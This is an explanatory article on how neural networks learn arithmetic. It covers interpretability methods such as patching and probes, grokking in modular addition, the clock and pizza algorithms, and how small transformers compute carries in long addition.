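# Learned Calculators in Neural Networks and Whether They Can Be Combined with Images, Speech and Language

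## What a calculator inside a neural network would be

A learned calculator is a group of components inside a neural network that computes sums, differences or products, and that formed through training on examples without a programmer writing it. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. Training adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, until the outputs match the examples. Training a network on a million sums therefore produces weights that give right answers, but no explanation of how they do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's early case studies toy models of ordinary addition and of modular addition, where the numbers run in a cycle as on a clock face.

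Using such a calculator in a system that sees, hears or talks raises two separate questions. The first is whether training on arithmetic alone produces a procedure for adding or something that happens to give the right answers on familiar numbers. The second is whether the result can serve as a module that connects to different modalities. A module is a part of a system that does one job and that engineers can reuse, move or replace without retraining the rest, and a modality is the form in which information arrives or leaves, such as text, image or audio. A network could hold a perfect adding procedure that nothing else can use because it depends too heavily on the network's own way of writing numbers, while a plain lookup table might make a serviceable module.

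Most of what researchers know about how neural networks do arithmetic internally comes from small networks trained only on arithmetic and from open models with a few billion weights. Outsiders studying current frontier models can mostly see only the models' answers and written working.

### The parts of a transformer, on one subtraction

Nearly all the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, through a stack of layers. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, has one token for each whole number up to about a thousand, so it reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens; a model that reads digit by digit would need seven. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this prompt as their running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which analysed how four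 open language models do arithmetic.

At each token's position the network keeps a list of numbers, its state there, and every layer adds to that list:

state after the layer = state before + what the attention heads add + what the MLP adds

An attention head moves information from one position to another. In the example, a head copies information about the 68 to the position of the equals sign, where the model must produce the answer. An MLP neuron works at only one position. It responds to a pattern there and adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by how strongly it responds. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores, called logits, of the numbers in that range. Each possible next token has a logit, and the model answers correctly if 158 has the highest one.

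A circuit is a subset of components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task. For arithmetic in Llama3-8B, it consists of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues found it by activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the activity of its components. Then they ran it on another, such as "226 − 68 =", while replacing one component's activity with the stored activity. If the probability of 38 rises and that of 158 falls, the answer depends on that component's activity.

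In ablation, a cruder method than patching, the experimenter sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks what the network can no longer do. Without the heads that copy the 68, for instance, the subtraction should fail. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching, partly because zero has no special meaning inside a network and partly because the experimenter can choose what differs between the two prompts. Patching in activity from "226 − 61 =" would identify the parts that process the second number, but not those that only register that the problem is a subtraction.

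Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit retains when researchers ablate everything outside it:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the score with every component ablated. Nikankin and colleagues scored performance by the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, and their circuit reached 0.96 on average over the four operations. This does not mean 96% of answers correct. If 158 gets 96% of the highest logit, then some other number holds the highest and the model answers wrongly. The researchers also used only prompts that the full model gets right.

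A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. In Llama3-8B, a probe could read the answer (158 in the running example) from the activity at the equals sign from layer 16 onwards.

### A table, many partial rules, or a procedure

A network could add two numbers from 0 to 999 by storing every sum. The full table would have 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million entries, or about half that if the network uses the fact that order doesn't matter. The method taught in school needs only a table of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, which gives the digit to write and the carry to pass on for every pair of digits, with or without an incoming carry. The same table works for every column. Allowing one more digit in each number makes the full table 100 times larger, so four-digit addition needs 100 million entries, while the school method still needs only 200.

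In the school method of addition, no column's digit is final until the carry from the column to its right is known. In 347 + 285, the units add to 12, which gives a 2 and a carry of 1. The tens then make 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, which gives a 3 and another carry of 1. The hundreds make 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the sum is 632. This method is an algorithm in the sense that matters for a learned calculator, meaning a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain, through intermediate steps that an observer can identify.

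A network can also get right answers without the table or the procedure, by summing many simple rules that each cover only some inputs. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do this, and they call it a bag of heuristics. Suppose one rule raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, another does so for every answer that ends in 8, and a third for every answer from 130 to 165. Only 158 gets all three boosts. Such a scheme can be accurate over a wide range and still fail on a particular pair of numbers, because one rule doesn't activate or adds too little to the score.

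Whether a network memorizes or computes may have no single answer, because it can do both with the same neurons. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a network that first learned general arithmetic rules, then memorized noisy examples in its training data by slightly altering the activity of neurons it already used for the rules. When the experimenters restored the activity from before the memorization in the finished network, most of the memorized answers disappeared and accuracy on the validation set returned to 100%.

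Behaviour is weaker evidence of a calculator. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models do better on operands that occur more often in training text. A procedure that works for all numbers would not be expected to do better on common ones. Memorised examples would produce this pattern, but so would a set of rules trained more on common numbers.

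### Four tests and their blind spots

Four tests help tell these possibilities apart: whether the network's answers are exact over a stated domain, whether they stay correct on inputs longer than those it was trained on, whether altering its intermediate values changes the answers, and whether the same computation can be reused in a new setting.

A calculator is exact if it gives the right answer on every input in a domain named beforehand. For three-digit addition, a computer can check all million pairs. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) holds that any accuracy below 100% proves that a network has not learned the rule at all. This seems too strict, because a network could follow the right procedure, get each column right 99.9% of the time, and still get only about 90% of hundred-digit sums right. There is evidence of roughly this kind for large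 models. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek were prompted to split numbers into digits and write out every step of one prescribed method. All three still made errors, and their accuracy followed a common curve as the numbers grew. Without a prescribed method, Gemini Pro did not fit the curve, perhaps because it used different methods for different lengths.

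Perfect accuracy is ambiguous too, since a lookup table containing every answer would also achieve it. Accuracy also can't always distinguish one real procedure from another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four using sorting and two using counting. They built a hundred transformers for each algorithm. All 600 scored above 96%, so the scores alone could not have separated them by algorithm.

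Length generalization means giving correct answers on numbers longer than any in training. In a typical set-up, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains a network on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests it on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts only if every digit is right and the network stops in the right place. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for longer numbers. Most ordinary transformers also fail. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), earlier work with specially formatted data reached two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy.

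The test can mislead in both directions. A network may run a sound procedure on the digit columns it was trained on but have no usable representation of columns it hasn't seen. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) gives evidence of this. A model trained only on addition failed on numbers longer than those in its training data. When a model was also trained on a related task with longer inputs, it could add longer numbers, often up to the length of that task's inputs, even though its addition examples were the same length as before.

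In the other direction, a network's success with 60-digit numbers doesn't show that it would succeed with 61. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and define "quus" as a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. All of that person's past answers fit "quus" as well as they fit "plus", though for 68 and 57 "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5. No finite set of right answers can therefore establish which function a network computes. Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how the network fails instead. A network that has learned the rule should get worse gradually as memory or precision runs short, but the models they tested on addition were near perfect up to their training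 length and collapsed just past it. A sudden collapse is a useful sign that a network hasn't learned the rule, although the co-training result shows that it can depend on what else the network was trained to do.

Looking inside the network avoids some of these problems. If a network adds 347 and 285 column by column, it holds the carry from the units column somewhere, and an experimenter who changes that carry from 1 to 0 should get 622 instead of 632. An arbitrary change could easily make the answer wrong, but it is much less likely to make it exactly 622.

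A probe cannot replace this experiment. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that because researchers train the probe separately from the model, its success shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. In one study the paper reviews, probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had trained on. A probe may also memorize its own training data. To check for this, researchers train it on randomly shuffled labels as a control and measure how much better it does on the real ones. If a probe finds a carry with 99% accuracy, researchers therefore have a reason to alter the carry and test whether the model uses it.

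Altering a network's activations can also miss things. If two attention heads each deliver the carry and either one suffices, patching one changes nothing. Some networks have backup components that take over when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the main component looked less important than it was. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Circuits found this way are seldom complete. Barez and colleagues say they usually explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and that components outside the circuit may handle the edge cases. This matters for a calculator, which should get edge cases such as 999 + 1 right.

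To test whether a calculator is a reusable module, researchers check whether the same components do the arithmetic when the numbers come from a word problem or a picture, or after the components have been moved into another network. Correct answers in the new setting are not enough, since a large model could have a second mechanism for it, so researchers have to patch or ablate the original components and see whether the answers change. Worse answers after ablation are still weak evidence, because removing a component that supports every task would have the same effect. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect on unrelated tasks too. Wrong answers in the new setting are also inconclusive, because the calculator may work but receive the numbers in a form it cannot use.

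A model's accuracy at solving problems directly is a poor guide to how well it can reuse a formula. Barman and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's open models on 214 pairs of word problems, each pair sharing a structure but differing in story and quantities. Solving the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% right and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When the models had to write a formula for the first problem and apply it to the second, they got 86.9% and 72.0%.

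### One pass, written working, and tools

A forward pass is one run through a network's layers, and it produces one token. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =" with the token 158, it has to do the whole subtraction in that one pass, without writing out any working. The number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, too few to carry through 40 columns one at a time, so it would have to handle many carries at once.

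Written working relaxes that limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can store a carry in the text. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research measured the length of task that frontier models can manage without a chain of thought (written reasoning). That length has doubled about half as often as an earlier estimate found for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A frontier model's high arithmetic score is therefore weak evidence of a good calculator in its layers, unless the experimenters ruled out written working.

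A model's written steps may not be how it reached its answer, either. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for addition: add the last digits and the carry, write down the result digit, drop the last digits, and repeat until no digits remain. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right, but it wrote every intermediate state correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, either it found the sum at least partly by another method, or its mistakes were in the bookkeeping and didn't affect the result. The scores don't show which. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 sums right.

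*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studied how models of one to eight billion weights turn their written working into a final answer. The models largely copied a number already in the text. When the experimenters shuffled the written steps, a small Qwen model kept 73% of its performance and a small Llama model kept 81%. The working may still have helped produce the number that was copied. But a patching experiment on the final token would mostly detect copying, so researchers looking for the calculator have to examine the earlier token where the number first appeared.

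With an external tool, the model writes an expression, ordinary software evaluates it outside the network, and the result comes back as text. The model still has to choose the operation, copy the operands without dropping a digit and read the result, and it can fail at any of these steps. If it does all three correctly, the combined system will pass the tests of exactness and length even if the model cannot add three-digit numbers in a single pass.

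## Addition on a cycle in networks trained on nothing else

On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12 and call 12 the modulus. Addition modulo p works the same way on a cycle of p numbers, from 0 to p − 1. The result is the ordinary sum, minus p if that sum is p or more. There are only p × p pairs of numbers to add, so for p = 113 an experimenter can check all 12,769 of them.

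Small networks trained only on addition on a cycle are the clearest example so far of neural networks learning an algorithm for arithmetic. Experimenters withhold many of the sums during training, so a network that had only memorized its training examples would fail on the withheld sums. The networks are also small enough for researchers to work out what most of the weights do.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but starts getting new ones right only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022), using two-layer transformers trained on tables of operations modulo 97. Each number had its own arbitrary token, with no digits and nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. The network saw some cells of the table and had to fill in the rest, which the researchers compared to solving a Sudoku.

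Their most extreme run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Smaller training sets made the delay longer. For a table of rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the cells in training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, helped most. It more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the alternatives. The networks failed to generalize on some tables. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training examples, even with 95% of the table.

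Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, neither of which uses a neural network. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Researchers have to look at a network's weights to find out what it has learned.

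### The trigonometric procedure

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 113. Their main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produced the answer in one forward pass. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the other 8,900 or so. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

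The procedure they found turns addition into rotation. First, the network's input weights convert each number into a point on a circle:

a → cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)

Here k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once in order. With k = 2, they go round twice, so consecutive numbers are twice as far apart.

Next, the network combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles. Writing w for 2πk/p, the school formulas for this are:

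cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These formulas multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input numbers. In two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same single frequency. The other two heads mainly strengthened the original waves, and the MLP neurons did the rest of the combining.

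Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the combined one:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the output weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. No step subtracts p, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds the results, so the logit of c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over those frequencies.

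If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, each number is one seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, from the next, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the angle of 2. The network computes this direction using products of the angles' cosines and sines. The cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The cosine of the sum is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, or 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°.

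The scores of the seven possible answers are then:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, 2 has the highest score, but the next-highest answers score 0.62. Adding the other two frequencies gives the right answer a score of 3 and every other answer a score of −0.5, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing new, since they give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1.

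With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the answers much less clearly. The main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52.

### Removing frequencies from the network

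Finding waves in a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses them, for the same reason that a successful probe doesn't. Nanda and colleagues therefore ablated the waves and measured the effect on the loss, an error score that is near zero when the network gives the right answer with high confidence. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

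Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers repeated the test one step earlier, at the output of the MLP neurons. Keeping only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies halved the loss, and removing those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values computed from a formula in sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

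The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the network does better without the remaining 5%. This is much stronger evidence than circuit studies usually provide, and it shows that the network has learned an algorithm for addition on its cycle of 113 numbers.

Four more training runs from different random starting weights produced the same procedure. Each run used three or four frequencies, but these varied between runs. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Networks for addition modulo 53 and 109 also used this procedure, as did two-layer transformers. The fit was worse in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, where the researchers identified only two frequencies, which explained 64% of the variation in the logits.

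### What happens before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final procedure, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five final frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training pairs, and its performance on them didn't depend on the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies hurt that performance more and more, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved because memorized answers still interfered with the procedure that was forming. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized part shrank away. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only then, at the end of a gradual change in the weights.

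Weight decay explains why the network ends up using the trigonometric procedure. A memorizing solution needs more weight for every additional example, while the procedure needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, the procedure needs less weight than memorizing, so weight decay favours it. Barez and colleagues describe this as a competition between two circuits, and note that Varma and colleagues used the idea in 2023 to predict two effects that they then confirmed. One is ungrokking, where a network that has generalized goes back to failing on unseen examples. The other is semi-grokking, where the late improvement is only partial.

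Other results from Nanda and colleagues fit this account. Their networks generalized at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs. So did networks for addition modulo 401 trained on 30% of the pairs, which is about 48,000. Without weight decay or a substitute for it, the networks modulo 113 never generalized. However, the million-step division run by Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the training method can have a similar effect to weight decay.

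### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure described above the "clock" and reported a second one, the "pizza". They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 with one whose attention they had fixed so that every head always gave both numbers the same weight. Fixed attention can add the two points on the circle but can't multiply them, so it can't combine angles the way the clock does.

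The pizza procedure starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The direction of the line is half the angle of a + b, so the network still has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and MLP neurons compute absolute values easily. The score of an answer c at frequency k comes out as:

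|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is small when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a circle of seven numbers, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.90 for the first pair but only 0.22 for the second. At frequency 2, it scores 0.90 for the second pair, so a network that uses several frequencies can compensate for pairs that score low at one of them.

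The network with fixed attention behaved as this formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its errors occurred at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary transformer got 100%. For each of the three isolated circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

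The researchers could also switch networks between the two procedures by training them with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Attention closer to ordinary made the clock more likely, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they switched to it. Some networks seemed to use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither procedure in a recognizable form. Among one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% arranged their numbers in clear circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. They also found numbers arranged along lines and in three-dimensional curves, and left most of these cases unexplained. Their threshold for a clear circle was strict, and a network that mixed two waves in one direction would fail it, so some of the excluded networks may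 still use waves. Even so, perfect accuracy on this task does not guarantee that a network uses a procedure anyone has identified.

### Whether it is all one algorithm

How much these networks have in common matters for interpretability as a whole. If networks trained on the same task learn the same thing, researchers can study a few small ones and apply the results elsewhere. If not, they may have to analyze each network separately.

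Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a common procedure across different tasks. They trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that can be done in sequence and undone. One example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the network reads two rearrangements and must name the one that has the same effect as doing both. They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement by a matrix (a square grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. For a cycle, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so addition modulo 113 is a special case of this procedure.

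Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this procedure every time, across seven groups and two types of network. But both the matrices and how many the network used varied between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers concluded that networks share principles (weak universality) but not identical parts (strong universality).

Even the shared principle is in dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, point out that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues and described a different mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their explanation with ablations much like those for addition modulo 113, so passing such tests evidently doesn't rule out a competing explanation.

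McCracken and colleagues propose that networks for addition on a cycle all follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, two remainders can determine a number. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus has no such factors, but waves of different frequencies can each narrow down the answer, and the network combines the results. In the table for p = 7, the scores at frequency 1 are positive only for answers 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2 they are positive only for 2, 5 and 6, and at frequency 3 only for 0, 2 and 4. The only number in all three sets is 2.

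The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113 and four frequencies picked at random, the right answer scores 4, and the formula implies at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores more than 0.4 lower. For a modulus of a million, twelve frequencies are enough for the same margin per frequency. The experiments found this logarithmic growth in transformers with fixed and ordinary attention and in networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it exactly, as the exact theorem would require.

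This is good evidence that such networks combine a few waves, but it doesn't settle whether the clock and the pizza are the same. The two differ in how the network computes each wave, which the abstract algorithm doesn't specify. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare it to writing one search method with different data structures. A network that got its answers without waves would be a counterexample, and the unexplained networks that Zhong and colleagues found seem the natural place to look for one.

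In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined what each neuron receives before it applies its cut-off. In both networks, the neurons for one frequency received the sum of the two waves, as in the pizza. They found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks, where those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention.

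Part of this disagreement may come from measuring at different points. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues found sums of waves in their inputs. Both can be true, because applying a cut-off to a sum of two waves creates product terms. The results on the final scores are harder to reconcile. On a measure where 0 means the right answer's score depends entirely on a − b and 1 means it doesn't depend on a − b at all, Zhong and colleagues got 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see some dependence in both. The two groups may mainly disagree about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm.

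The two unifying papers share several authors, so the second is not an independent check of the first. Later papers haven't settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies multiplication modulo a prime, says the remainder account unifies all known addition algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which gives a network several separate vocabularies for the same numbers, still describes the mechanism as the clock.

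### What the cycle leaves out

Addition modulo 113 is a much smaller task than ordinary addition. The network has tokens only for the numbers 0 to 112, so it can't be tested on longer numbers than it was trained on. Because each number is a single token, there are no columns and no carries, which are the hard part of adding long numbers. The only wrap-around occurs when a sum reaches 113 or more, and turning past the top of the circle handles it.

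Larger models do not always use this exact procedure for clock arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, also uses waves for problems about cycles of 7, 12 or 24, but it first computes the ordinary sum and then converts it to the cycle.

Each of these networks also does only one operation with one modulus. Its frequencies are built into its input and output weights. A network that uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 therefore could not simply pass its intermediate results to one that uses 2, 9, 19 and 31, even if both follow the same abstract algorithm.

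The tokens have no fixed meaning. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, once the symbols are renamed. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that adds 2 and 3 on a cycle of six numbers could equally be multiplying 2 by 6 modulo 7. To use such a network with handwriting or speech, engineers would need one component to turn each numeral into the right token and another to translate the answer back.

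## Adding long numbers: how carries are computed

445 + 554 is 999, and 445 + 555 is 1000. Raising the last digit of one number by 1 changes every digit of the answer and adds a fourth. Addition on a cycle has no carries, but a network that writes ordinary numbers digit by digit has to compute them. If it writes from left to right, it must work out whether the units column produces a carry before it can write the first digit.

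A column whose two digits sum to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does. A column whose digits sum to exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one from the right. With random digits, the probabilities of these three cases are 45%, 45% and 10%. A carry travels far only through an unbroken run of columns that sum to 9, so each extra column makes the chain ten times rarer. Random sums therefore contain few long chains, whether they are used to train a network or to test it.

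### Writing the answer backwards

Writing the answer's digits in reverse order removes most of the difficulty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights on addition written in four formats. The plain format was "128+367=495". The reversed format gave the answer as 594, with a marker at each end of the example. The other two formats included written working, with one giving each column's digit and carry and the other spelling out every step. The network reached 100% accuracy with every format except the plain one, and it needed fewer examples when the format gave more detail.

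Reversing the answer helps because each digit then depends only on two neighbouring columns. The network adds the two digits in the current column to the incoming carry, which it can work out from the column it has just finished. The input digits in that finished column are enough to determine the carry unless they sum to 9. In that case, the network can use the digit it wrote there, which is 0 if the column received a carry and passed it on, and 9 otherwise. For 445 + 555, the network writes 0 for the units. The tens digits sum to 9, and the carry from 5 + 5 makes 10, so it writes another 0. That 0 shows that the tens passed on a carry, so the hundreds also give 0, and the last digit is 1.

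Some of the improvement may have come from the end markers, which the plain format lacked. Lee and colleagues found that both formats improved when they padded numbers with zeros to a fixed length, and that a single marker could replace the padding. The choice of examples also mattered. Random three-digit sums contain almost no one-digit numbers and few cases with zero or three carries. When the researchers balanced the examples by number of digits and carries, accuracy rose in every case.

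A format that allows a simple right-to-left procedure doesn't ensure that a network learns addition that way. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers at once and tracked the error on each answer digit during training. The networks did not learn the digits in the order a person would work them out, even when the answer was reversed. Reversed output is also awkward inside a larger system. Lee and colleagues found that it could lower accuracy when they fine-tuned (trained further) a model already trained on ordinary text.

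### A one-layer adder and its blind spot

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how a small network adds when it has to write the answer from left to right. Their main model had one layer and three attention heads. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions, so it could not have answered new questions from memory.

For a typical answer digit, each of the three heads attends to a different column. One head supplies the last digit of the current column's sum before any carry is added, which has ten possible values. Another indicates whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. The third indicates whether the column to the right of that one produces a carry. This makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the MLP stores the right digit for each. They didn't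 confirm this by experiment, though the MLP is large enough to store all 60.

Ablation supports the view that the heads perform different tasks. On questions without carries, the model's average loss was 0.05. Replacing the output of either carry head with its average raised the loss to 0.08, while doing the same to the digit-sum head raised it to 3.7. Across all questions, the head that attends two columns to the right mattered least, as expected, because its information rarely changes the answer.

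The model can handle a carry through one column that sums to 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100, but not through two. It computes the thousands digit of 445 + 555 from the thousands, hundreds and tens columns. Those columns are the same in 445 + 554, so the model cannot distinguish the two problems when it writes that digit. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then found it in the model's answers, which is better evidence for their explanation than if they had fitted it to known errors.

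This failure barely lowers overall accuracy. In 1.35% of random five-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more columns that sum to 9. A model that failed on all of these and nothing else would be 98.65% accurate. A one-layer model of this kind, trained for a later study, made 12,621 errors in a million questions, an accuracy of 98.74%.

### Three states for each column

In the later study, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried to eliminate these errors. Adding heads to the one-layer model or giving it more examples with long carry chains did not lower its loss, but adding a second layer, with three heads per layer, did. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also traces failures on long chains to heads that each cover only three adjacent digits, but reports that models with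 more than three heads add well. The two studies may have tested extra heads at different depths.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, mostly with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training questions to make rare cases such as long carry chains more common. From the models' internal activity they then derived a procedure that works from left to right. It labels each column 1 (carries), 0 (doesn't carry) or U (uncertain, because the digits sum to 9). The units column is never uncertain, since nothing arrives from its right. To combine a label X with the label Y to its right, the rule is:

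combined label = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

| Column | 445 + 554 | 445 + 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9, so U | 4 + 5 = 9, so U |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9, so U | 4 + 5 = 9, so U |
| Units | 5 + 4 = 9, so 0 | 5 + 5 = 10, so 1 |
| Combined carry into the thousands | 0 | 1 |

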